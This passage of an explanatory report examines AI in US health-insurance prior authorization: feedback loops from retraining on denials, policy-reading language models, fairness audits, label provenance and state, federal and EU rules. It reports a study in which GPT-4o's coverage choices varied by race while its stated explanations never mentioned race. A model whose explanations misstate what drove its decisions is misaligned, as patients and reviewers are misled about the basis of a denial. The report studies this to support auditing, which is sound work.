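| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts, unknown outcomes |
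|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three networks have practically identical AUCs. But the first predicted a much better chance of recovery for patients with unknown outcomes than the experts did, and the third was much less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. The experts could also be wrong, so agreeing with them does not prove that a prediction is right. An insurer that asked clinicians to estimate what denied care would have achieved would face the same uncertainty.

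### How one denial can lead to the next

Missing outcomes matter more if an insurer keeps retraining its model, because each denial can affect the records behind later decisions. Suppose that an insurer denies physical therapy to a patient with back pain, and that it uses a model to estimate need from patients' records. A feedback loop could develop as follows:

1. The patient goes without therapy, so his record shows no sessions and no notes from a therapist.
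2. His record now looks like that of someone with a milder problem.
3. The insurer retrains its model, which gives him and similar patients a lower need score.
4. When his doctor next asks for therapy, the low score sends the request to a stricter review, and the reviewer denies it.
5. The new denial enters the archive, and the insurer uses it in the next round of training.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, calls a loop self-fulfilling if the model's predictions lead to decisions that confirm them. In one medical example, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors give only supportive care, and the patient dies. Loops can also be self-negating, as when a hospital follows up with patients who have a high predicted risk of returning and fewer of them return. A denial could have this effect too. If the patient with back pain ended up needing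 emergency surgery, his record would show a serious problem and his need score would rise, but only after the denial had harmed him.

A self-fulfilling loop can level off. In an invented example, reviewers wrongly deny 10% of a clinic's qualifying requests. The insurer trains a model on these decisions and shows reviewers the predicted denial rate. The reviewers keep making their original mistakes and also deny a further share of qualifying requests equal to half the predicted rate. With retraining each year, wrongful denials rise from 10% to 15%, then 17.5%, and level off at 20%. If *k* is the fraction of the predicted rate that reviewers add to their denials (here 0.5), the limit is 10% / (1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.9, reviewers would end up denying every qualifying request.

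Errors also leveled off in a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Its recommendation system made decisions that raised or lowered the chance of the outcome by 20%. The model was unbiased at first, but it was retrained on the altered outcomes. Its errors grew for about 10,000 steps, then settled at around 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

Ordinary accuracy checks may miss the harm. In the clinic example, the model's error falls from 5 percentage points in the first year to 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third, while more patients lose care they need. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a medical model can keep predicting well after its use has made some patients worse off. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that institutions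 should evaluate such models as changes in policy, by their effects on decisions and on people's lives.

### Requests and appeals that never happen

Doctors may also stop asking for services that they expect an insurer to refuse. Suppose a clinic sends 100 requests a year and the insurer denies 30. If the doctors stop sending 25 of those 30, the insurer receives 75 requests and denies 5. Its denial rate falls from 30% to about 7%, although 30 patients still go without the service. The archive has no record of those 25 requests, so appeals and re-reviews of denials would miss them. To find them, an auditor would have to compare the clinic's requests with its patients' conditions.

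A model that predicts appeals could create another loop. UnitedHealthcare explored using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials would be appealed, according to the Senate investigators. An insurer might use such predictions to correct likely mistakes before patients have to appeal, or to find patients who are unlikely to object. If 80% of appeals succeed, a denial with a 50% chance of being appealed will stand 60% of the time. A denial with a 2% chance will stand about 98% of the time, which saves the insurer more on average. Denials would then become more common among the patients least likely to appeal. Few of those denials would be reversed, and a later model could treat them as correct.

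The theory, simulations and medical examples show that these loops can happen, but not how common they are in insurance. UnitedHealthcare's authorization model came close to such a loop, because it relied on denial rates and denials rose in early testing. The Senate report does not establish whether the company fed the higher rates back into the model, or whether patients received less care as a result.

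## Do models that read the coverage policy avoid the problem?

Some newer systems use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare a patient's medical record with the insurer's written coverage policy. Such a system doesn't have to predict what reviewers would have decided, so an insurer can build one without training it on past approvals and denials. It can still reproduce past rationing if that rationing is written into the policy's criteria, if the insurer tunes the model on past decisions or gives it some as examples, or if the insurer evaluates it against past reviewers' decisions.

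### From policy to recommendation

The policy might require the hip-fracture patient in the opening example to need skilled therapy every day. A model trained on past decisions would estimate how often reviewers denied similar requests. A policy-reading system instead splits the policy into criteria, searches the hospital's notes for evidence on each, and recommends approval if she meets them.

Anterior, a New York company, sells a system of this kind. An industry case study, Points of Light's *Removing Inefficiencies During Prior Authorization Using an AI-Enabled Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2025), describes how the system was introduced at WNS-HealthHelp, a contractor that reviews requests for a Pennsylvania insurer. The software converted the contractor's guidelines into decision trees, and the contractor's clinicians checked the results in repeated trials. In preliminary data, the software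 automatically approved about 75% of incoming requests and sent the rest to staff.

Anterior's system either recommends approval or escalates the request to a person, and never recommends a denial. HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, describes the same arrangement in Medicare's WISeR pilot, and HIT Consultant's *Optum Launches AI Platform to Erase Prior Auth Friction* reports that Optum's tool for insurers is not allowed to deny coverage automatically either. With this design, a misreading that counts against the patient causes a delay instead of an automatic refusal. But the staff who receive the escalated request can still deny it for any of the reasons they used before.

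### What reading the policy can fix

Some of the wrongful denials that the inspector general found in 2022, including those for the neck injection and the Botox treatment, happened because the insurer misread a rule or overlooked part of the file. A system that read both correctly could have avoided these mistakes. It could also adapt quickly when coverage rules change, as they did in 2024, because the insurer would only have to supply the new text, while a model trained on past decisions would need new decisions to learn from.

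These advantages depend on how well the model reads. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested six models on 222 invented cases based on South Korea's national rules for cancer drugs. The patient met every condition in a third of the cases and failed at least one in another third. In the rest, the record lacked information needed to decide. When given the official guideline, the models classified 78% to 89% of the cases correctly.

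The models did much worse when information was missing, recognizing only 45% to 70% of those cases. In almost all the cases they missed, they guessed that the patient was eligible. In a system that can only approve or escalate, such a guess would approve a request that a person should have checked. That favors the patient, but an insurer that notices the cost may want to make the system stricter, and its past denials would be a convenient guide for doing so.

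Models have performed worse on complete reviews. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, on processing requests in a simulated insurer's office. Each agent had to check the policy, take the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent completed 41.3% of these tasks. A single missed step could fail a task, so the failures were not necessarily wrong coverage decisions. Across the whole benchmark, which also covered providers' work, 13.2% of failures came from misreading the text of a criterion.

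In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) raised one model's success on the insurer's tasks from 8% to 39% by adding a description of what a finished review of each case should contain. They had only 25 such tasks, so the figures are rough. On a different test, *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models got 65% to 74% of payment decisions on medical claims right. Most of the models in these studies are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

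### When the rules are too coarse

Even a model that reads the coverage policy perfectly can't settle a case if the policy isn't detailed enough. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, argue that fixed rules work for simple requests, such as a low-cost test with clear indications, but work less well when the decision depends on how an illness has developed or how a patient responded to earlier treatment.

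Lenert and colleagues propose training models instead on cases labeled by expert panels that include patient representatives. Providers would send every insurer the same set of clinical data. Before being used, each model would undergo a public review that tested it on cases judged by national clinical leaders. The panels would consider the interests of patients, providers and payers together, which now often happens only in an appeal or a lawsuit.

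Panel judgments are a better source of labels than an insurer's denials, but the proposal would still use past decisions. Lenert and colleagues suggest building a base model from the millions of authorization decisions made each year, then adjusting it with a smaller set of panel judgments. They note that models of this type can learn a new task from 100 examples or fewer. A hundred judgments might teach the model to follow the panel on spinal surgery without changing what it learned from past decisions about home oxygen. Lenert and colleagues acknowledge that biased data could entrench existing problems in how health systems allocate care, and they expect the panels to reduce some of this bias.

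The 2023 criticism of rules written in computer code applies less to language models. Such rules cannot easily use a doctor's free-text notes, while a language model can read the notes and describe a trend in them. But somebody still has to interpret a standard as vague as "reasonable and necessary", and past cases are one way to learn how. The choice of whose judgments to learn from therefore matters most where the policy is vague.

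### Rationing written into the policy

A model that reads a restrictive policy correctly will apply the restriction. The criteria in the earlier MRI case required an x-ray first, so the model would hold up every MRI request without one, including any that a sympathetic reviewer might have let through.

Many policies also require step therapy, in which a patient must try one treatment, often a cheaper one, before the insurer will pay for another. Awan and Raza (2026) note in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* that these rules are meant to control costs but can delay appropriate treatment, and that several states now require exceptions for patients who have already tried the required drug without success.

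Written rules can be harsher than past practice. The experts who checked Seo's Korean cases noted that some drug combinations are reimbursed in practice even when patients do not strictly meet the guideline. A model trained on past decisions might learn this leniency, while one that follows the guideline would not. The advantage of a written criterion is that patients and doctors can challenge it if the insurer publishes it.

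Insurers' criteria may also influence models that were not given them. Awan and Raza asked three language models to write authorization letters for 45 invented patients. They gave the models each patient's history but withheld the insurer's likely reasons for denial. In 16 cases, the main obstacle was a step therapy rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully addressed the rule in 15 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14 and GPT-4o in 8.

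This suggests that the models had learned common insurance rules from their general training text. They did less well when insurers' criteria were new, discretionary or inconsistently published. This background knowledge is useful to a doctor writing a letter, but in an insurer's system it might lead a model to treat a failed first treatment as required even when the policy does not require one. Awan and Raza did not test this, but an insurer could by removing the step therapy rule from a policy and checking whether the model still applies it.

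A result from χ-Bench is also consistent with models having absorbed coverage rules. When Chen and colleagues removed the library of medical policies and drug criteria, one agent's success rate on the insurer's tasks barely changed. Removing the instructions for the insurer's work cut that rate from 32.0% to 17.3%. The agent may have already known the common criteria, or the tasks may have depended more on following the right procedure.

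### Past decisions as tuning data and examples

Vendors usually adjust a policy-reading system to fit each customer, which can bring back reviewers' habits. At WNS-HealthHelp, Anterior's staff met the contractor's clinicians weekly so that the tool would learn to handle "unwritten rules and interpretation styles". According to Points of Light, the tool's accuracy was above 95% within weeks and reached 99.24% after further work to align it with the clinicians. That gain may have come partly from correcting real mistakes and partly from copying the clinicians' preferences.

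An unwritten rule can be sound medical judgment that the policy's writers left out, or a habit of treating expensive care with more suspicion, as Humana encouraged for long-term care hospitals in its training slides. A system that learns both kinds of rule will apply both, and people can't tell them apart by reading the written policy.

This kind of tuning seems to be common. Cohere Health checks requests against each health plan's policies and uses "historical authorization data to test and refine our models", according to the vendor's product page, *85% of prior authorizations approved in real time with AI-powered intelligence*. The page does not specify how the company treats old denials that were wrong. Medical Economics (2026) describes specialized health care AI as "continually fine-tuned with feedback from expert human reviewers".

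Past decisions can also affect a model that wasn't trained on them, if the system retrieves similar cases and shows them to the model alongside the policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured this effect on 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, using the public policies of nine companies and agencies. They presented each request with three near-copies and changed only the decisions recorded for the copies.

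When the recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Adding a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points, and telling the model not to rely on them reduced it to 29. Three of the six other models also followed the recorded decisions. The largest Claude and GPT models in the test did not, so more capable models may be less susceptible.

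The past cases still influenced the models when the decisions were left out. All six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases shown with a request were strong than when they were weak. A borderline request apparently looks worse next to a strong one.

Yao and colleagues did not test health coverage, and past decisions influenced DeepSeek much less when the cases were not close copies of the request. But insurers receive many nearly identical requests. If an insurer has wrongly denied a series of nursing-facility stays, a system that retrieves those cases could repeat the error even though the policy supports approval.

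### Anterior's fairness test

Anterior has published an unusually detailed check of its own system. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested the system on 7,166 real requests covering 27 medical guidelines. Registered nurses trained in utilization review read the same documents as the system and either approved each request or escalated it. The team counted every disagreement with the nurses as an error by the system.

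The system and the nurses agreed on 94% of requests. In 230 cases the system approved a request that a nurse had escalated, and in 203 it escalated one that a nurse had approved. Selvaraj and colleagues then compared error rates between groups of patients. They decided in advance that a gap under 5 percentage points would be too small to matter.

| Groups compared | Requests | Error rates | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points |
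|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Non-White and White | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |

The results for sex, age and income stayed within the margin after the team adjusted for differences between guidelines. The result for race was inconclusive. Only about 13% of patients had a usable race or ethnicity in their records, and 164 of those patients were non-White. After adjustment, the range of possible gaps extended slightly beyond 5 points. The test had only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

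Selvaraj and colleagues make a good argument against requiring equal approval rates, similar to the earlier one about lung cancer screening. Illnesses and treatment guidelines differ by age and sex, so requests from two groups may qualify for coverage at different rates. Comparing errors across groups avoids this problem, as long as the decisions counted as errors are actually wrong.

The 5-point margin is generous, however, for a system whose overall error rate is 6%. Groups with error rates of 6% and 10.5% would be within the margin, even though the second rate is 75% higher. The measured gaps for sex and age were far smaller than this. The test also counts unnecessary escalations and mistaken approvals together, although only the escalations delay care, so a group could have more delays and still have an average total error rate.

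The largest limitation is the use of reviewers as the standard, which is the problem of checking fairness against biased labels. Suppose that 100 patients in each of two groups qualify for a service, and that reviewers wrongly refuse 10 in the first group and 20 in the second. The table compares a model that copies the reviewers exactly with one that approves everyone who qualifies:

| Model | Errors measured against reviewers | Measured gap | Patients wrongly refused | True gap |
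|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers | 0% and 0% | 0 points | 10% and 20% | 10 points |
| Approves all who qualify | 10% and 20% | 10 points | 0% and 0% | 0 points |

The copy passes the test perfectly, and the correct model fails it by twice the allowed margin. In Anterior's study the nurses could only approve or escalate, so a biased nurse would have escalated one group's qualifying requests more often. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' judgments may be biased. Their study gives good evidence that the system disagreed with the nurses about equally often for women and men and for younger and older adults, but it can't show whether the nurses treated these groups fairly.

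Seo and colleagues instead derived the correct answers for their Korean benchmark from the written guideline. Clinical experts and a utilization review nurse checked the answers, initially agreeing on 95% of the cases. Using the guideline removes past reviewers' habits from the test, but any rationing in the guideline remains.

### Changing only the patient's details

Researchers can also test a model without having a correct answer for each case, by changing a patient's race or income, keeping the medical facts the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this way. They asked it to act as an insurer's medical reviewer with limited resources and choose how surgeons should rebuild the tongue after cancer surgery. The options were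 a skin graft or a flap of tissue from the forearm. The flap costs more but can preserve speech and swallowing better.

Across 19,900 simulated decisions, the model's choices varied widely between patients with the same cancer. Among 30-year-old men, it approved the flap for 30% of Black patients, 60% of White patients and 73% of Asian patients. At age 60, the gap between Black and White men was only 5 percentage points. Income had an inconsistent effect. Describing patients as well off in the prompt raised approval rates for young Black patients but lowered them for young White patients.

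When the patients differed only in age, sex and race, the model's explanations never mentioned race or sex. When the prompts gave race and socioeconomic status instead, some explanations stated that these were irrelevant, even though the approval rates clearly differed. A reviewer who checked only the stated reasons, such as recovery time or cost, could have missed the pattern.

Wu and colleagues had deliberately left out the details that surgeons use to choose between the two operations. When they added the extent of the surgery and a statement that the flap would give better results, the model approved the flap at least 99% of the time for every combination of age, sex and race. It still approved the flap less often for patients with a history of substance use: 90% of the time for smokers, 77% for heavy drinkers and 60% for people who used illegal drugs, compared with 100% for patients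 with none of these histories. Some caution about smokers might be medically reasonable because smoking can affect healing, but the model cited poor healing as a reason both for and against the flap.

The prompt contained no coverage policy, so the test measured the model's own judgment. A precise policy would probably leave less room for such differences, and a vague one might leave a lot. An insurer could find out by repeating the test with its own policies and real requests.

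Some tests of medical decisions have found a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites two audits of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In one, on emergency triage, models made harmful changes to patients' priority because of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not because of race, language or insurance. In the other, switching the patient's gender changed 10% to 44% of decisions, depending on the model.

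## How can an auditor trace where a label came from?

Changing a patient's age or race in a test request can show how a model behaves, but not where the behavior came from. If the insurer trained the model on past decisions, an auditor has to go back to those decisions and find out who produced each label, when, under which rule, and what happened to it afterwards. Where the records are incomplete, statistical tests can fill some of the gaps.

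### A record for one denial

In the opening example, an insurer denied a hip-fracture patient's nursing-facility stay and then approved it on appeal. A full provenance record for that denial might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invented patient | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided | Physician 27, working for a contractor | An unusually strict reviewer or contractor, or a denial that software issued alone |
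| Policy version | Medicare's nursing-facility criteria, 2026 text | A denial under a rule that no longer applies |
| Reason code | Lack of medical necessity | A code that does not match the written explanation |
| Clinical or administrative ground | Clinical | A paperwork refusal that a model would treat as evidence about health |
| Documents seen | Surgeon's notes, but not the therapist's assessment | A missing or overlooked document |
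| Time spent | 4 minutes | A decision too quick for anyone to have read the file |
| Model recommendation shown | "Home with visiting therapists," software version 2.3 | A label that partly copies an earlier model |
| Appeal and final result | Appealed; approved | A reversed denial that still counts as a denial in the training data |

CMS's planned reporting format would supply some of these entries, but the fields described earlier do not include how long the reviewer spent, which documents they opened or what a model recommended. An insurer's own software may log these details, but if it did not save them at the time of the decision, nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later.

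Who made the decision matters because some denials involve no individual judgment. KFF describes a federal case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without evaluating the medical necessity of each one. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the affected patients. In an archive with only two labels, those denials would look the same as denials made by a physician.

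The time a reviewer spent on a case is harder to interpret. Four minutes may be enough for an experienced physician to decide a clear case, but not to read a 200-page file, so an auditor should compare the time with the length of the documents.

Recording the model's recommendation guards against circular labels, where a new model learns partly from an old model's output. This happens if a physician follows the software's advice to send a patient home and the new model is trained on that denial. The software version is also worth recording, because a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best made this point to state insurance regulators in August 2026, according to minutes in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers from the National Association of Insurance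 Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate.

Even a complete record can't show whether a denial was right, because the reviewer may have opened every document and used the current policy but misread it. The record is most useful for finding groups of labels to examine more closely, such as every denial under a rule the insurer has since withdrawn.

### Documenting a whole dataset

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one of the best-known standards for documenting machine-learning datasets, the datasheet, which they modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, what each record contains, who collected and labeled it, how they cleaned it and what others should not use it for. For an insurer's archive, an honest answer to the first question would be that staff created the records to decide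 whether to pay for care, not to train a model.

Researchers often leave out such details even when they commission the labels themselves. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined 164 papers, mostly on machine learning with Twitter posts. Of the 74 papers whose researchers had obtained new labels from people, 24% did not report who the labelers were, 47% did not describe the instructions they received, and 85% did not describe any training. Nearly half did not indicate whether more than one person had labeled the same item. Of the 37 that used several labelers per item, 26 reported how often the labelers agreed.

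Some of these teams may have followed good practices without describing them. The sample covers only one kind of research, so the percentages do not apply to insurers. Geiger and colleagues would not have counted an insurer's denials as human labeling, because their definition included only labels that people made for the classification task. Insurers' reviewers never received instructions for labeling data to train a model, so a dataset of denials needs more explanation than one labeled for that purpose.

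In the team's own work, five students labeled each paper independently, and on average all five gave the same answer to 67% of the questions. Agreement rose to 85% in a second round with revised instructions. But as few as two people checked each paper in that round, and two people agree more easily than five. They also had a summary of the first-round labels, which may have influenced their answers. Clinicians who re-review an insurer's denials should not see the original decision, because it could influence them in the same way.

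Health researchers have more specific standards. Healthsheet, from 2022, adapts the datasheet to medical data. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, has researchers define the outcome they predict and, if it depends on someone's judgment, describe the qualifications of the people who assessed it. A study that used denials as labels would have to describe the qualifications of the insurer's reviewers. But these standards are for research, so an insurer that publishes no study of its model doesn't have to follow them.

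Most documentation of this kind is descriptive. Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments with altered labels appear earlier, propose adding a Data Bias Profile, which measures three problems: too few records from a disadvantaged group, biased labels, and features that reveal group membership. In their experiments, having too few records did less damage than is commonly assumed, so an auditor who only counts each group's patients in the archive could miss the more serious problem of biased labels.

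Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a proof of concept. They designed its measures to need no outside information, so a developer can calculate them easily. This limits the profile's use for denials, because decisions alone cannot separate patients' needs from reviewers' strictness, as the example of groups A and B showed. A profile can identify a suspicious pattern, but concluding that the labels are wrong requires outside evidence or an assumption about patients' needs.

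### Comparing reviewers

If an insurer has not recorded why its reviewers made their decisions, an auditor can still test whether it mattered who reviewed a request. Suppose an insurer sends each request to whichever reviewer is free, and one reviewer denies 30 of 300 requests (10%) while another denies 54 of 300 (18%). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If 8 points is the true gap, the two reviewers would decide at least 8% of such requests differently, though the test does not show which reviewer was right.

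Comparing two reviewers' decisions assumes that they received similar cases. If the insurer sends difficult requests to senior physicians, those physicians may deny more of them for good reasons. The auditor can compare the patients' ages, diagnoses and requested services, but the reviewers' caseloads may also differ in ways the data do not record.

The auditor should test whether denial rates vary more across all reviewers than chance would explain. Comparing only the strictest and most lenient reviewers from a long list is misleading. If 50 reviewers each handled 300 requests and all had the same 14% chance of denying any request, luck alone would still produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest denial rates.

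An insurer can also give a reviewer the same case again some months later to see whether the decision changes. Researchers use this check on people paid to label data online. Geiger and colleagues cite an analysis of 17 datasets in which labelers judged the sentiment of texts. The labelers' consistency with themselves did not exceed 0.8 in any dataset, where 1 is perfect. Insurance reviewers have more expertise and clearer criteria, so they may be more consistent. The check works only if reviewers do not remember the case and the policy has not changed in the meantime.

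### Comparing dates and insurers

When an insurer changes a rule, an auditor can estimate how many denials depended on it by comparing labels from just before and just after the change. Suppose an insurer stops requiring an x-ray before an MRI. It denied 16% of MRI requests in the three months before the change and 11% in the three months after. Over the same period, its denial rate for CT scans, which the rule did not cover, fell from 8% to 7%. If MRI denials would also have fallen by one point without the change, the old rule accounts for the other four points, or about a quarter of the earlier MRI denials.

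This calculation assumes that nothing else affected MRI requests differently from CT requests, which could easily be false. Doctors who know about the change may hold back requests until the new rule takes effect, or start sending requests they previously thought hopeless. Many rules also change on January 1, when new members join and insurers update their software. The 2024 change in Medicare Advantage's coverage rules has this problem because it took effect at the start of a plan year.

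An auditor who does not know when a policy changed can look for sudden jumps in the denial rate and then search for a memo, a new contractor or a software launch from around that date. This is a good way to find leads, but a long series of monthly rates will contain some jumps by chance.

Comparing insurers on the same service, as the inspector general did for nursing-facility denials, can reveal practices that did not change during the period. Such a comparison assumes that the insurers receive similar requests, which an auditor has to check. Suppose two insurers each deny 5% of nursing-facility requests for hip fractures and 20% of those for strokes. If hip fractures make up 80% of the first insurer's requests and 40% of the second's, and strokes make up the rest, their overall denial rates will be 8% and 14%, even though both deny requests for each condition at the same rate.

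An auditor can compare insurers more fairly by looking at requests for the same diagnosis from the same hospital. Even then, an outlier may be the only insurer applying the rules correctly, and the comparison will not reveal a mistake that all the insurers share.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

None of these comparisons can establish that a particular label is wrong. For that, independent clinicians have to judge the cases again, as they did in the inspector general's 2022 study. Suppose they re-review 400 denials chosen at random and find that 52 were wrong, which is 13%. The 95% margin of error is

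1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400) ≈ 0.033

The error rate among all the denials is therefore probably between 9.7% and 16.3%. The margin of error depends mainly on the sample size, so a sample of 400 cases would give an auditor nearly as precise an estimate for a million denials as for ten thousand. To reduce the margin to one percentage point, the clinicians would have to review about 4,350 cases.

An overall error rate also does not show whether errors are more common for some services. If only 40 of the 400 denials were for physical therapy, an error rate of 13% among them would have a margin of about 10 percentage points. An auditor who wants to compare two services needs a large sample of each. With 400 denials per service and error rates near 13%, the margin around the difference would be about 4.7 points.

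The calculation assumes that every denial had the same chance of selection and that the clinicians judged each case correctly, so the margin of error does not include their mistakes. If they wrongly faulted 3% of correct denials and missed 10% of the wrong ones, a measured rate of 13% would mean a true rate of about 11.5%. The clinicians also have to see only the records the insurer had at the time. If the hospital has since sent the therapist's assessment, they might fault a denial that was reasonable when the insurer made it.

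An auditor who includes approvals in the sample can hide the original decisions from the clinicians, who then can't assume that every case was a denial. Including approvals also fills the largest gap in the evidence on insurers' labels, which is the share of approvals that were wrong. In the earlier example, the insurer approved 92,600 of the archive's 100,000 requests. If the clinicians re-reviewed 400 of those approvals and found that 8 were wrong, the 2% error rate would imply about 1,850 wrong approvals in the archive, compared with about 960 wrong denials. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or nearly 700 cases.

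### What state regulators can ask for

KFF's overview of US rules on AI in coverage decisions includes none that explicitly requires an insurer to show who made a model's training labels. The closest is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire the NAIC is developing. Regulators in 12 states began testing it in March 2026. The NAIC released a fifth draft at the end of August and planned to consider a final version at its fall meeting.

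Insurers that receive the questionnaire may have to list their AI systems, including those for prior authorization, and describe how they tested any high-risk models. Exhibit D of the questionnaire has 25 rows for types of data used to train or test a model, including aerial images, driving behavior, medical records and weather. For each type, the insurer explains how the model uses the data and whether they came from inside the company or from a vendor.

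Exhibit D therefore covers the origin of data, but not specifically of labels. It has no row for past coverage decisions, though a regulator could specify them in the last row, which is for other data, or request a data dictionary that defines each field. Even then, an insurer could truthfully answer that the decisions came from its own records without identifying the reviewers, policies or appeals behind them. Adding a question about who decided the cases in the training data and under which rules would provide most of the missing information.

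The questionnaire is optional for regulators, who can shorten it or add to it. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that insurers' trade groups have criticized the project heavily. In comments on an earlier draft that the NAIC published, one industry association recommended deleting Exhibit D, calling it an "overly burdensome manual process" with unclear and very broad data elements. The complaint has some merit for health insurers, which have to work through rows on vehicles and natural disasters. A shorter version for health insurance could drop those rows and add past decisions.

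State regulators also have more general powers. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023. According to KFF, the bulletin specifies that regulators can ask about the development, use and outcomes of any AI system, including a vendor's. Those questions could cover training labels, but answers may be harder to get when a contractor built the model. NOLHGA (2025), an association of state insurance guaranty funds, reports that another NAIC group is drafting a framework to give regulators access to third parties' data and models.

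### State laws on AI in coverage decisions

Nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, a guide for health plans, counts seven states that set new rules in 2026. The largest group of these rules takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Most of these laws concern how insurers make decisions. Illinois, for example, allows only a clinical peer to deny a request as not medically necessary, and Alabama requires AI-based decisions to take account of the patient's own history and circumstances. In 2025, four states passed bills to stop insurers from using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

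A ban on automated denials does not cover a model that can only approve requests, such as the one CVS built, although such a model can still affect who waits. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three-quarters of health plans reported using AI to approve requests, while 8% to 12% used it to support denials.

Other provisions concern a model's results. California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically for accuracy and reliability. An insurer that measures accuracy against its own past decisions could meet this requirement with a model that repeats the errors in those decisions. Washington requires insurers to apply AI tools fairly and equitably, but a fairness check that uses those past decisions as labels could miss the same errors.

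Auditors have the best chance of seeing the labels under inspection laws. The Texas insurance commissioner can audit an automated system for utilization review at any time, and a thorough audit could include its training data. But a right to inspect records does not require an insurer to keep them. Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have instead given regulators more direct access to information about denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. A regulator with both kinds of access could check a model's labels against the original case files.

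### Federal rules and the dispute over state laws

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage govern coverage decisions but not the data used to build a model. They require the clinical review of denials described earlier and bar insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed further rules on bias in these plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. Medicaid's rules for private plans require a person with suitable expertise to make any denial but do not directly address AI.

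Most workers with coverage through a job are in plans that the employer funds itself, and a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts those plans from state insurance laws. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF notes that the government has not yet explained what this means when an insurer uses AI. It is therefore unclear whether a patient could use the requirement to learn how a model's labels were made.

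The Trump administration also wants to limit state AI laws in general. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and a later policy framework recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" ones. The National Health Law Program argues that the order cannot override state laws, though it may discourage states from enforcing them. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly passing such laws anyway, while Congress had stalled.

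If Congress acts, laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions may be more vulnerable than regulators' older powers. The framework would let states keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The NAIC's questionnaire relies on states' existing authority to examine insurers, so it might survive even if some newer laws do not.

### The European Union's data rules

The EU's AI Act covers the origin of labels in much more detail, at least for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires developers to have suitable practices covering where their data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how the data are labeled. Developers must also state what they assume the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For a model trained on denials, that means stating whether a denial is meant to represent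 a lack of medical need, a failure to meet the coverage rules, or only the insurer's past behavior.

Developers must also examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they would if an insurer retrained a model on decisions the model helped to make. According to the German technology association VDE, the required documentation also covers how data are labeled and cleaned and how dataset versions are traced. But Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not define how developers should detect bias in practice.

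These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

They may also not apply to the models most like those US insurers use. The Act's high-risk list includes AI for pricing and assessing risk in health insurance, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives health insurance claims management as an example of a use outside that category. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid under a policy is different from assessing a customer's risk. A private insurer's prior authorization model would probably fall outside the category for the same reason.

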